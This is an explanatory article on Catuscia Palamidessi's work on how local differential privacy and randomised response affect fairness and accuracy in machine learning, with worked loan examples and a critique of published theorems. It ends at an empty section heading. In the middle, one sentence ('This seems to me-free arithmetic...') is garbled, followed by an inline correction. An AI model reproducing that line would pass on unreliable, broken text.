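# Catuscia Palamidessi on privacy, fairness and accuracy in machine learning

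## Why Palamidessi studies privacy, fairness and accuracy together

Catuscia Palamidessi is an Italian computer scientist and a director of research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where she leads the Comète team. Her background is in formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to prove what a program can or cannot do. Her biography in *Conférences plénières*, the speakers' page of the French privacy workshop APVP, covers work from early results on concurrent systems to a method for hiding a person's exact location. An advanced grant from the European Research Council (ERC) paid for much of the work described here through the HYPATIA project, which ran from October 2019 to September 2024, according to *Curriculum Vitae of Catuscia Palamidessi* (2023).

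According to Inria's project page, HYPATIA set out to let organisations collect personal data for statistics while people protect their own data, with no trusted party in between and the best possible trade-off between privacy and utility (how useful the data remain). That aim did not include fairness, but the results listed in the final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, include a study of how privacy noise interacts with several notions of fairness.

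Privacy and fairness both concern a model's use of sensitive attributes such as race or gender. A model has a privacy problem if someone can work out a person's sensitive attribute from its output, and a fairness problem if that attribute unduly influences the output. *On the Duality of Privacy and Fairness* (2023) treats the two problems as mirror images for this reason. The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the attribute solves both, and fixing either problem can make the model less accurate.

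### How noise protects a person's data

Deleting the names from a database protects hardly anyone. In her lecture slides *Trustworthy AI*, Palamidessi notes that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of the US population, so anyone with a voter list can put names back on medical records. Letting outsiders only query the database is safer, but someone can still combine exact answers that are individually harmless and narrow the possibilities down to a single person. Her remedy, which is standard in the field, is to randomize the answers.

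Differential privacy (DP) is the usual way to say how random. Call two databases adjacent if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism K, meaning the procedure that produces the answers, satisfies ε-differential privacy if for every pair of adjacent databases x₁ and x₂, and every set S of possible outputs,

P[K(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[K(x₂) ∈ S].

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. In machine learning, the database is the training set and the output is the trained model. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows.

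In central DP a trusted curator holds everybody's true data and adds the noise. Under local differential privacy (LDP) each person randomises their own data before sending it, so that nobody needs to trust the curator. The definition changes to match. For any two values v₁ and v₂ that a person might hold, and any report y, the local mechanism L must satisfy

P[L(v₁) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[L(v₂) = y].

Google's Chrome browser and Apple's iPhone keyboard collect data in this way, according to *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024), which Palamidessi wrote with Makhlouf, Arcolezi and Tamara Stefanović.

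The simplest local mechanism is older than the definition. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response (RR) in 1965 for surveys on subjects that make people evasive. In the version for k possible values, k-RR, a person reports the true value with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the other k − 1 values with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). The first probability is exactly e^ε times the second, so the mechanism uses up the whole allowance that LDP gives it.

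For a yes-or-no attribute (k = 2) at ε = 1, each person reports the true value with probability 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%, and the opposite value with probability about 27%. If 300 people in a thousand belong to a minority, on average about 408 will report that they do, and only about 219 of those reports will be true. Nobody can be sure whether any one report is true, but an analyst who knows ε can still estimate the 300 from the total, so the data remain worth collecting.

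The problem gets worse when an answer has many possible values. Palamidessi applies the same rule to an answer that can be any whole number from 50 to 250, so k = 201. At ε = 1, the rule outputs the true number only about 1.3% of the time, and she calls the result "not very useful".

### Three measures of a gap between groups

In the summer-school lecture *Addressing algorithmic fairness through metrics and explanations*, Palamidessi (2021) explained the fairness measures with the example of a bank loan, which can also illustrate privacy and accuracy. A is the sensitive attribute, ethnicity, with the value 1 for one group and 0 for the other. X is the applicant's income, Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 if the bank should lend). Real data usually also contain proxies, features such as a postcode that are not sensitive in themselves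 but correlate with ethnicity and can reveal it. Income can also be a proxy.

Imagine 100 applicants from each group, and a model that lends to everyone with a high income and to nobody else.

| | Group A = 1 | Group A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 60 | 20 |
| High income and would repay | 54 | 18 |
| Low income | 40 | 80 |
| Low income and would repay | 10 | 20 |

Statistical disparity (SD) is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions:

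SD = P[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1] − P[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0].

The model lends to 60% of one group and 20% of the other, so SD is 0.40. Palamidessi considers requiring a difference of zero "usually too strong". If incomes are unequal, the bank could comply only by lending to some people whose income is too low.

Conditional statistical disparity (CSD) makes the same comparison among people who are alike in X:

CSD = P[Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 1] − P[Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 0].

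Here the measure is zero at both income levels, because everyone with a high income gets a loan and everyone else is refused, whichever group they belong to. The measure permits any gap between the groups that income explains, regardless of why the incomes differ.

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) looks only at people whose true outcome is favourable:

EOD = P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1] − P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0].

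In the first group, 54 of the 64 people who would repay get a loan (84%). In the second group, 18 of 38 do (47%). EOD is the difference between these rates, 0.37. The same model is perfectly fair by the conditional measure and badly unfair by the other two, so anyone who claims that noise "improves fairness" needs to name the measure.

Equal opportunity, which requires EOD to be zero, ignores everyone who would not repay. Palamidessi points out that the bank could be generous to such people in one group and strict with them in the other without affecting the measure. Its reliance on Y is another weakness. Makhlouf and Arcolezi warn that the data may hold past decisions, possibly unfair ones, in place of true outcomes. A bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

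Accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches the true outcome. The model above is right about 162 of the 200 applicants, or 81%. A model that lends to everybody is right about the 102 who would repay, or 51%. This is the trivial accuracy for these data, the highest that any single answer for all applicants can achieve. Yet lending to everybody brings SD, CSD and EOD to zero, and it gives perfect privacy because the model doesn't use anyone's data.

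This seems to me-free arithmetic the plainest reason for keeping all three properties in view.

*Correction: the line above is garbled and should read "That arithmetic is the plainest reason for keeping all three properties in view."*

Palamidessi shows that privacy alone is not enough with the example of a mechanism that answers 150 to every question. It satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0, the strongest level, but she calls it "totally useless". Similarly, a proof that privacy and fairness are compatible is of little use until we know how much accuracy remains.

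### Conflicting findings

The first experiments suggested that privacy harms fairness. In 2019 Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov published *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*, a study of DP-SGD, a central method that limits each record's influence on training and adds noise at every step. According to Makhlouf and Arcolezi's summary, the noise lowered overall accuracy and widened the accuracy gaps between groups that already existed in the original model.

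In 2020, Pujol and colleagues studied decisions that allocate resources using noisy statistics. They found that modest noise might make a negligible difference to fairness, while strict privacy harmed some groups much more than others. This can happen with simple counts because the standard noise added to a count has an average size of 1/ε, however large the count is. At ε = 0.1, the average error is about 10, which is 20% of a community of 50 people but 0.02% of a city of 50,000.

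In 2023, Mangold and colleagues proved that the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart shrinks at a rate of √d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of model parameters and n the number of training records. Quadrupling the records cuts this bound on the difference to a quarter, and quadrupling the parameters doubles it. The result is reassuring for small models with plenty of data, such as the logistic regressions on which they tested it. The bound is much weaker for a huge model with few records, so the result doesn't contradict the 2019 findings.

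All of that concerns central DP. Studies of local noise had mixed results, and Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, found slightly better fairness with little loss of accuracy. Their title nearly reverses the one from 2019, but the findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared how *accurate* a model is for each group, while the measures defined above mostly compare how often each group gets a favourable answer. DP-SGD also adds noise to everything the model learns, whereas randomised response can be applied to the sensitive attributes alone.

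### What Palamidessi herself argues

Palamidessi's own statements concern specific relations between privacy, fairness and accuracy, and are not a general call to study the three together. In one part of her 2021 lecture, she starts from the popular belief that equal opportunity is fully compatible with privacy and accuracy. She then presents negative results that limit this belief, including a proof that for some data equal opportunity rules out anything better than trivial accuracy, even without privacy. She closes with two open problems. The first is to find the data distributions for which equal opportunity offers a good trade-off with accuracy. The second is to find those for which removing the sensitive feature during training improves fairness without much loss of accuracy.

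In the abstract for her 2024 workshop talk, Palamidessi describes privacy and fairness as ethical issues that big data and machine learning raise, and proposes applying one statistical technique to both.

In the 2024 paper, Makhlouf, Arcolezi and their two co-authors observe that most of the contrasting claims rest on experiments alone, and conclude that the field badly needs a "systematic and foundational study" of privacy and fairness. They call their own theorems a step in that direction. Others want joint analysis too. In *SoK*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) object that researchers have mostly studied fairness, interpretability and privacy in isolation, although they interact. *Learning to Walk Impartially on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) argues against ranking any one of fairness, privacy and utility above the rest.

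The second of her 2021 problems, about removing a feature, is connected to randomised response. At ε = 0, a person reports a yes-or-no attribute truthfully half the time, so the report carries no information and training on it amounts to deleting the attribute. Raising ε gradually restores that information. The question therefore extends to every level of noise between full disclosure and none.

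## Experiments on randomising several sensitive attributes

Hiding one sensitive attribute does little if its proxies stay in the data. In 2023 Palamidessi and her colleagues therefore released two experimental studies in which they randomised several attributes at once, at many levels of ε, and measured the gaps between groups.

### Noisy training data, true test data

Both studies follow the same protocol. The researchers set aside part of a dataset for testing and train the baseline model on the rest. They then randomise only the sensitive attributes in the training records and train a second model with the same algorithm and settings. Both models then make predictions for the test records, which still contain the true attributes. Only the noise in training differs, so it should account for any change in accuracy or fairness. The researchers average the results over 20 runs to reduce the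 effect of chance.

Arcolezi and colleagues do not randomise the test records because they want to protect the people whose data train the model. One threat to them is membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training set. In the 2024 theory paper, Makhlouf and Arcolezi add that a deployed model will probably receive true data, and that proxies may reveal the true value anyway.

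A deployed model is unlikely to receive true data, because people who randomise their ethnicity out of distrust for the bank have little reason to reveal it when they apply for a loan. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, study the case where the bank has only the randomised attribute, both in training and when it makes decisions. They construct a model that treats the *reported* groups equally but still discriminates between the true ones. There are also legal obstacles. According to *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), rules may restrict or forbid even collecting an attribute such as race, and using it for each decision can count as "disparate treatment".

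LinkedIn, for example, knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey (Osoba, He and colleagues, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, 2026). For most members, it has no true value to test a model on. Its engineers apply randomised response even to the survey records before using them to measure fairness, and they also rely on probabilities estimated from surnames and locations.

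The measured gap between groups can change considerably depending on whether a model is tested on true or randomised attributes. Suppose a model lends to everyone in one group and nobody in the other at some income level. With true attributes, the gap in lending rates at that income is 1. If applicants instead submit an attribute randomised at ε = 1, about 73% of the favoured group and 27% of the other group get the loan, so the gap is 0.46. Testing on true data is therefore the stricter test of a model that uses the attribute directly. The narrower gap also has a drawback, because 27% of each group get the other group's decision.

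Mozannar and colleagues show that when an auditor has only randomised attributes, comparing the reported groups understates the true gap, even for a model that does not use the attribute. With two groups of equal size and ε = 1, a true gap of 0.40 would appear as about 0.18, because each reported group contains many members of the other.

The protocol is still valid, but its results apply to services that learn from noisy data and then receive true data. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) adopted the same setup to compare LDP mechanisms in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*.

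### Small gains in the first study

Arcolezi and colleagues tested seven LDP protocols, including k-RR, at values of ε from 0.25 to 50. Their learning algorithm was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They used three datasets and randomised four attributes in each:

- Adult has 45,849 records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $26,000. The authors randomised gender, race, native country and age, and measured fairness by gender.
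- ACSCoverage has 98,739 records from Texas, and the model predicts whether a person has public health insurance. Here they randomised disability, age, sex and education, and measured fairness by disability.
- LSAC has 20,427 records of law students, and the model predicts who passes the bar exam. They randomised race, gender, family income and full-time status, and measured fairness by race.

The gaps between groups generally narrowed a little. In the baseline model for Adult, women received favourable predictions at 0.44 times the rate of men. At ε = 0.25 that ratio rose to about 0.48, still less than half, and statistical disparity fell from 0.37 to about 0.34. Equal opportunity difference also narrowed. Accuracy and the other performance measures fell by only about one percentage point.

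The noisy models achieved this with settings the authors had tuned for the baseline. This matches the central-DP experiments they wanted to challenge and, if anything, puts the noisy models at a disadvantage. The authors saw similar trends when they repeated the experiments with two to six sensitive attributes, chosen anew for each run.

The choice of protocol affected accuracy more than fairness. k-RR and subset selection, which reports a small set of values likely to include the true one, gave the best overall trade-offs. The authors attribute this to the fact that several of the other protocols can produce contradictory records, such as a person who is both a man and a woman. Binary local hashing, which reduces every value to a single bit before adding noise, consistently gave the worst accuracy.

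### How to split ε between attributes

When a person reports several attributes separately, the privacy losses add up. Four reports at ε = 1 each give a guarantee of only ε = 4 for the whole record. To keep the total at ε, each attribute must get a share of it, and the usual method is to split it evenly. Arcolezi and colleagues propose to split it in proportion to the number of values an attribute can take. If attribute j has kⱼ possible values, its share is

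εⱼ = ε · kⱼ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_d),

where d is the number of sensitive attributes. Since k-RR garbles attributes with many values the most, those attributes need more of the budget to stay useful.

The effect on Adult is drastic. Its four attributes have 2, 5, 41 and 74 values, 122 in total, so gender gets 2/122 of ε, or less than 2%. Applying the k-RR formula at ε = 10 gives these probabilities of a true report:

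| Attribute | Possible values | Even split | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92% | 54% |
| Race | 5 | 75% | 27% |
| Native country | 41 | 23% | 42% |
| Age | 74 | 14% | 86% |

Even at ε = 50, where the authors consider that almost no privacy remains, the proportional rule reports gender correctly only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The rule therefore almost deletes gender while keeping age largely intact, which probably explains much of its success. With an even split, the fairness measures returned to baseline once ε was large, whereas those for Adult stayed slightly better at every ε tested with the proportional split.

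The advantage therefore depends on the protected attribute having few values. If the aim were to test a model's fairness across ages, the same rule would barely randomise age and would hide all the other attributes.

The authors conclude that the proportional rule is also better for accuracy when sensitive attributes have many values, but their evidence is mixed. The proportional rule preserved accuracy better on Adult, but the even split was better on ACSCoverage, where age has 50 values and education 24. On LSAC, where no sensitive attribute has more than five values, the two rules performed about equally.

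### Randomising one attribute or several

The first study always randomised several attributes, so it couldn't show whether that was better than randomising the protected attribute alone. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, again including Palamidessi, compared the two approaches in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023). They used only k-RR, trained random forests, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A journal version appeared in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2024.

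They generated 100,000 synthetic records and also used two real datasets. One was a version of Adult with 32,561 records. The other covered 5,915 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the Compas software had scored for risk of reoffending. The model had to predict whether a defendant's risk score was above a threshold, and the protected attribute was race.

On Compas, the baseline's statistical disparity was 0.23. Adding strong noise to race alone reduced it to 0.15. Noise that strong is nearly equivalent to deleting race, so most of the original disparity must have come through other features. Randomising race, gender and age together reduced the disparity to 0.

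The statistical disparity of zero may have arisen because the Compas model gave nearly everyone the same answer. The model had only four inputs, and randomising three of them left only the number of prior offences intact.

The synthetic data give better evidence that proxies matter. In these data, the gap disappeared at ε = 2 when Makhlouf and colleagues randomised all three attributes, but only at ε = 0.1 when they randomised the protected attribute alone. They attribute the difference to proxies, but extra noise on the protected attribute could also explain it, because the multi-attribute method adds more noise to that attribute at the same ε. With the 12 possible combinations of values in these data, the protected attribute keeps its true value about 67% of the time at ε = 2, against 88% when it is randomised alone.

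However, the noise on the other attributes must also have contributed. At ε = 0.5, randomising the protected attribute alone gives a true report only 62% of the time, which is noisier than 67%, yet a gap remained.

### Independent and combined randomising

There are two ways to randomise several attributes. Independent k-RR randomises each attribute separately, using a share of ε for each. Combined k-RR treats a whole record, such as "woman, aged 40, born in France", as one value among all the possible combinations and randomises it using the whole of ε.

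Suppose a record has three attributes with 2, 2 and 6 possible values, and ε = 5. Under the proportional rule the independent method gives them budgets of 1, 1 and 3. It reports each two-valued attribute truthfully with probability 0.731 and the six-valued one with probability 0.801. The probability that the whole record is true is the product,

0.731 × 0.731 × 0.801 ≈ 0.43.

The combined method has 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible records to choose from, so it reports the true one with probability

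e⁵ / (e⁵ + 23) ≈ 0.87.

Combined k-RR therefore keeps the record far more accurate under the same formal guarantee. It also reports each two-valued attribute correctly about 93% of the time, against 73% for the independent method. At ε = 0.5 the difference almost vanishes. The combined method reports the true record about 7% of the time and the independent method about 6%, while guessing would give 4%. This fits Makhlouf and colleagues' observation that the two methods have similar effects on fairness when privacy is strong and differ only when it is weak.

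They don't differ in a consistent direction, though. The paper reports these equal opportunity differences:

| Data | ε | Independent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 4 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Adult | 8 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The independent method came much closer to zero on Compas, and the combined method came slightly closer on Adult. (The paper's list of tested levels does not include ε = 4, so that label may be a mistake.) Yet the paper concludes without qualification that combined randomising reduces disparity more efficiently at weak privacy, and Makhlouf and Arcolezi repeated this claim in 2024. The Compas result contradicts the claim, and the gap between the methods was wider there than on Adult.

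The same paper's recommendations are more careful. It explains the two results by how strongly the sensitive attributes depend on each other. Race, gender and age are only weakly related in Compas, and the paper recommends the independent method for such data. The five sensitive attributes in Adult (gender, age, race, marital status and native country) are more closely related, which, according to the paper, favours the combined method.

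The number of possible values could also explain these results. With few combinations, as in the worked example, combined k-RR leaves the protected attribute nearly intact, and the gap remains. In Adult, gender, race, native country and age alone have 30,340 combinations, based on the value counts from the first study. At ε = 8, combined k-RR would report a person's age correctly only about 10% of the time, against about 64% for the independent method. Age is a plausible proxy in a model of income, so the combined method may narrow the gap on Adult by destroying more information. The two datasets differ in both dependence and number of values, so they cannot settle which explanation is right, but an experiment that varied the dependence while holding the number of values fixed could.

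### Gaps that grow

The favourable results mostly concern how often each group gets a favourable prediction. Gaps in accuracy widened in several experiments. On ACSCoverage, Arcolezi and colleagues found that the baseline was 17 percentage points more accurate for the group they class as unprivileged, and that training on noisy data widened the difference to 30 points. Makhlouf and colleagues found that gaps in accuracy and in precision (the share of favourable predictions that turn out to be right) widened on the synthetic and Compas data and stayed about the same on Adult. They had expected the gaps to widen, since noise usually makes a model less accurate and the loss can fall mainly on one group.

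This undercuts the "NO disparate impact" in the first study's title, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues had measured disparate impact in 2019 by the accuracy for each group. The evidence better supports the claim that LDP usually narrows gaps in favourable predictions. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh summarise the two studies as showing that LDP on sensitive attributes improves fairness and that stronger privacy improves it further, but they don't mention the accuracy gaps.

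Makhlouf and colleagues also reran the Adult experiment with different income thresholds for a favourable outcome. With the threshold at $10,000, the baseline treated men and women almost equally among people whose true outcome was unfavourable, but training on randomised data widened the gap. They therefore make an exception to their advice that LDP reduces disparity, noting that the noise may introduce unfairness if the baseline is already fair.

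Changing the threshold also changed which group the noise affected more. Most people have a favourable outcome at $10,000, but not at $50,000. At $10,000, and at a threshold near the middle, noise reduced accuracy more for women and raised their rate of favourable predictions more. At $50,000, it reduced accuracy more for men and lowered their rate of favourable predictions more. The authors found the same pattern on Compas after accounting for which group was privileged there.

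A plausible reason is that a model that can no longer tell the groups apart tends to give both the answer that is more common overall. We can't tell from the size of the gap alone who gained or lost. If most applicants for a loan succeed, noise would narrow the gap mainly by approving more people from the unprivileged group, whereas at a selective college it would mainly lead to more rejections in the privileged group.

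## When randomised response narrows, removes or reverses a gap between groups

If noise keeps a model from telling two groups apart, the model has to treat people the same way when their other features are identical. In the 2023 experiments, this usually narrowed the gap between groups. Makhlouf, Arcolezi, Stefanović and Palamidessi worked out when noise must narrow the gap and presented the proofs at the IEEE Computer Security Foundations Symposium in July 2024. They consider one sensitive attribute with two values and, as in the experiments, randomise it only in the training data.

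### How noise mixes two groups

Take all loan applicants with the same features x, say a middle income. For each group a, the proofs use the margin by which favourable outcomes outnumber unfavourable ones:

Δₐ = P[Y = 1, X = x, A = a] − P[Y = 0, X = x, A = a].

Both probabilities are shares of everyone in the data, so a group's size matters as well as its repayment rate. Makhlouf and Arcolezi assume that the model predicts whichever outcome is more common in the training data for each combination of features and group, and that it predicts the favourable outcome in a tie. This is reasonable when many records share each combination, but with exact incomes most combinations occur only once, so a real algorithm has to generalise from similar people.

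After randomisation, the records labelled a contain a share p of group a and a share 1 − p of the other group, where p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1). Their margin is therefore a mixture of the two true margins:

Δ′ₐ = p · Δₐ + (1 − p) · Δ of the other group.

If both margins have the same sign, any mixture of them also has that sign, so noise changes nothing for people with these features. If the signs differ, enough noise changes the sign of one group's margin.

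Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants have a middle income:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 250 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Group 0 | 100 | 200 | −0.10 |

The baseline model lends to group 1 and rejects group 0. At ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), p is 2/3, and the records labelled 0 contain on average 150 people who would repay and 150 who would not. At this and all smaller values of ε, the model lends to both groups. Its decisions in group 0 are then correct for 100 people instead of 200, so accuracy drops by 0.10.

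Now suppose that only 50 people in group 0 would repay and 350 would not, which makes Δ₀ = −0.30. Group 0 then has the larger margin, and the model rejects *both* groups once ε falls below ln 1.5 (about 0.41). It turns away 250 people in group 1 who would have repaid and avoids 50 bad loans, so its accuracy falls by 0.20.

In general, the group with the larger margin keeps its answer, and the other group's answer changes to match. The switch comes at the logarithm of the ratio between the margins, ignoring their signs, and accuracy falls by the size of the smaller margin. Only the group whose answer changes loses accuracy, which helps explain why gaps in accuracy sometimes widened in the experiments while gaps in favourable predictions narrowed.

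Both outcomes count as equality, but in one of them nobody gets a loan. *On the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, 2023) nevertheless concludes that in general "the unprivileged group benefits from privacy". The 2024 paper concludes that this group benefits more than the privileged one, but if the model rejects everyone, the unprivileged group gains only relative to the privileged group. Even in the first example the benefit is mixed, because 200 of the 300 new borrowers would not repay.

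Makhlouf and Arcolezi also stress that their results hold whether the disadvantaged group is a minority or a majority. That is correct for the direction in which the gap changes, but group size also affects which group's decisions change. If group 0 in the table were three times as large with the same repayment rate, its margin would outweigh group 1's, and noise would lead to rejections instead of loans.

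### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest guarantee concerns conditional statistical disparity, the gap between groups among people with the same features. The gap after training on randomised data (CSD′) always lies between the baseline model's gap (CSD) and zero. Each model makes a single prediction for each combination of features and group, so the gap is either complete or absent. Noise can leave a gap or remove it but cannot reverse it, because it changes the prediction for at most one of the two groups. If the baseline makes the same prediction for both groups at some feature values x, the model trained on randomised data does too.

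Statistical disparity adds up the decisions at all feature values, so it requires another assumption, *uniform discrimination*. If one group has a higher rate of favourable outcomes than the other at some x, its rate must be at least as high as the other's at every x. Makhlouf and Arcolezi find this assumption natural. A parole system that is biased against an ethnic group for minor crimes is unlikely to be biased in its favour for major ones.

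Without this assumption, removing a gap at one income could widen the overall gap. Suppose 30% of each group have an income at which the model lends only to group 1, and 20% have an income at which it lends only to group 0. These gaps partly cancel, so SD is 0.10. If noise removes only the gap in favour of group 0, SD rises to 0.30.

When discrimination is uniform and there are no proxies (the features are independent of the sensitive attribute), SD′ also lies between SD and zero. Enough noise then removes the gap, as does deleting the attribute.

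Real data nearly always contain proxies, and there the guarantee is weaker. If group 1 has the higher rate of favourable outcomes at some x, and hence nowhere a lower one, the theorem says only that

SD′ ≤ SD.

Nothing stops SD′ from falling below zero, where the gap is against group 1.

Often the gap merely shrinks, in steps, because each feature value has its own threshold. One of the paper's synthetic datasets, S6, has five feature values and mild proxies. Applying the lemma to its published frequencies gives these results:

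| ε | Group 1: favourable predictions | Group 0: favourable predictions | SD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.79 | 100% | 32% | 0.68 | 77% |
| 1.39 to 1.79 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 76% |
| 0.34 to 1.39 | 85% | 50% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Below 0.34 | 85% | 79% | 0.07 | 70% |

Group 0 gains at the first and last steps, but at the middle step it gains nothing and group 1 loses. The last step reduces accuracy far more than the other two. An organisation that stopped at ε = 1 would remove about half the gap and lose two percentage points of accuracy.

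### How proxies can reverse a gap

Makhlouf and Arcolezi built the dataset S5 to show a reversal. The two groups are equally large, but their features differ:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Share of group 0 | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Δ₁ | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Δ₀ | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

The baseline rejects everyone at X = 0 and accepts everyone at X = 2. At X = 1 it accepts only group 1. It therefore accepts 46% of group 1 and 6% of group 0.

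The margins at X = 1 have a ratio of 1.4, so when ε is below ln 1.4 (about 0.34), the model accepts both groups there. This adds 88% of group 0 to those accepted and raises the group's acceptance rate to 94%, while group 1 stays at 46%. In the experiment, the gap went from 0.39 against group 0 to 0.46 against group 1, close to the 0.40 and 0.48 predicted from these frequencies.

Whether the result is worse depends on the measure. The noisy model treats people with the same features alike, which the baseline did not do at X = 1. Equal opportunity difference also changes sign, from 0.72 to −0.13 on the published frequencies, but becomes much smaller in magnitude. Only statistical disparity ends up larger. Someone who thinks X is a legitimate ground for the decision would say that noise has removed the discrimination and revealed a difference in X that the discrimination had masked. A critic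 who suspects that X reflects past injustice, or is a proxy for the sensitive attribute, has no reason to accept that.

The gap can reverse without extreme noise. In the similar dataset S3, the threshold is about 1.54, so the gap has already reversed at ε = 1. It ends at 0.33 against group 1, slightly smaller than the original 0.39 against group 0.

### Simpson's and Yule's paradoxes

The theorem for data with proxies also covers cases in which the overall gap and the gaps at each feature value already point in opposite directions before randomised response. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables changes within subgroups of the population. In early Covid-19 data, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), the share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within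 every age group. Such a reversal can occur only if the variable that defines the subgroups, here age, is correlated with the one being compared, here the country. In the fairness setting, a feature correlated with the group is a proxy, so the reversal cannot occur in data without proxies, which is why the theorem for such data is much stronger.

Here noise can make the overall gap worse but never better. Imagine that a bank rejects everyone with a low income, accepts everyone with a high income, and in the middle accepts only group 1:

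| | Low | Middle | High | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Group 0 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Group 1 gets the better treatment at the middle income but has the lower acceptance rate overall, and SD is −0.20. If noise makes the model accept both groups at the middle income, group 0's acceptance rate rises to 70% and the gap grows to 0.50. If noise makes the model reject both there, group 1's rate falls to 10% and the gap grows to 0.30. An organisation that saw only the original acceptance rates might wrongly expect noise to help group 1.

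*Yule's association paradox* is the special case in which two variables are associated in the whole population but not within any subgroup. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people who sleep in their clothes wake up with headaches more often, but the association disappears among people who drank equally the night before.

The synthetic dataset S4 has this structure. The model rejects everyone at X = 0 and accepts everyone at X = 1, whatever their group. But 94% of group 1 and only 68% of group 0 are at X = 1, which produces an SD of 0.26. Both groups' margins are negative at X = 0 and positive at X = 1, so mixing them cannot change any prediction. The gap remained at ε = 0.1, the strongest noise tested, because it comes entirely from X, which randomised response on the sensitive attribute does not change.

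Makhlouf's earlier slides did not account for this possibility. They gave SD as zero whenever the groups' outcome rates are equal at every x, but the published theorem establishes only that noise leaves SD unchanged.

### The assumption behind equal opportunity

For equal opportunity difference, Makhlouf and Arcolezi state the same kind of guarantee as for data without proxies: EOD′ lies between EOD and zero. They assume that the recorded outcomes are *reliable*, which they define as

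P[Y = 1 | X = x, A = 1] = P[Y = 1 | X = x, A = 0].

In the loan example, applicants with the same income are equally likely to repay in both groups.

Taken literally, this assumption makes the theorem almost trivial. If repayment rates are equal at every income, the two margins have the same sign everywhere, so the noise changes no predictions and EOD′ equals EOD.

The proof actually uses a different condition, namely that among people with a favourable outcome the features have the same distribution in both groups:

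P[X = x | Y = 1, A = 1] = P[X = x | Y = 1, A = 0].

Dataset S7, which the paper gives as an example of reliable outcomes, meets this second condition but not the printed one. At X = 0, everyone in group 1 has a favourable outcome, compared with about 36% of group 0.

The theorem is informative when the second condition holds and discrimination is uniform. People who would repay then have the same spread of incomes in both groups, so the argument for data without proxies also applies to them. This is a demanding condition, which fails if the creditworthy members of one group tend to earn less. EOD can then change sign, as it does in S3 and S5.

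### Testing the theory on data

Makhlouf and Arcolezi trained random forests on six synthetic and four real datasets and averaged the results over 100 runs. The synthetic results fit the theory well. In S1, which has no proxies, the margins 0.35 and −0.15 put the threshold at ε = 0.85, and the gap began to shrink there. It then declined gradually to zero, although a single sharp drop would fit the lemma better. The decline was probably gradual because chance in the randomisation decides the result of each run near the threshold. The largest loss of accuracy was 0.2, in S2, where the lemma predicts 0.22.

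On real data the changes were smaller:

| Dataset | Disadvantaged group | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Compas | Black defendants | SD fell from 0.21 to 0.15 |
| LSAC | Black law students | SD fell from 0.13 to 0.09 |
| Adult | Women | Acceptance rate rose from 91% to 93% |
| German credit | Women | No stable trend |

Compas is an instance of levelling down, because the rate of favourable predictions fell for non-black defendants and did not change for black defendants. In Adult and LSAC, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and did not change for the other. This matches the balance of outcomes in the data, since about three quarters of the Compas records have an unfavourable outcome and most records in Adult and LSAC have a favourable one.

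Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute the erratic results on German credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, to a failure of uniform discrimination, meaning that which sex does better depends on credit history. The rate of favourable outcomes minus the rate of unfavourable ones is 0.77 for women and 0.58 for men among applicants with a poor credit history, but 0.18 for women and 0.35 for men among those with a good one.

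That explanation is incomplete. All four differences are positive, so a model that used only credit history and sex would accept everyone with or without noise. The instability must involve the other features, and the authors concede that credit history may be the wrong feature to look at. Sample size may matter too, because each test set has only 200 people, of whom about 62 are women.

Compas has the same problem in reverse. If the majority rule used only race and the number of prior offences, it would give every defendant the unfavourable prediction, leaving no gap to narrow. The real datasets show that gaps tend to shrink in practice, but they hardly test the theorems. A proper test would require computing the margins for every combination of the features the model uses.

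### More than two groups

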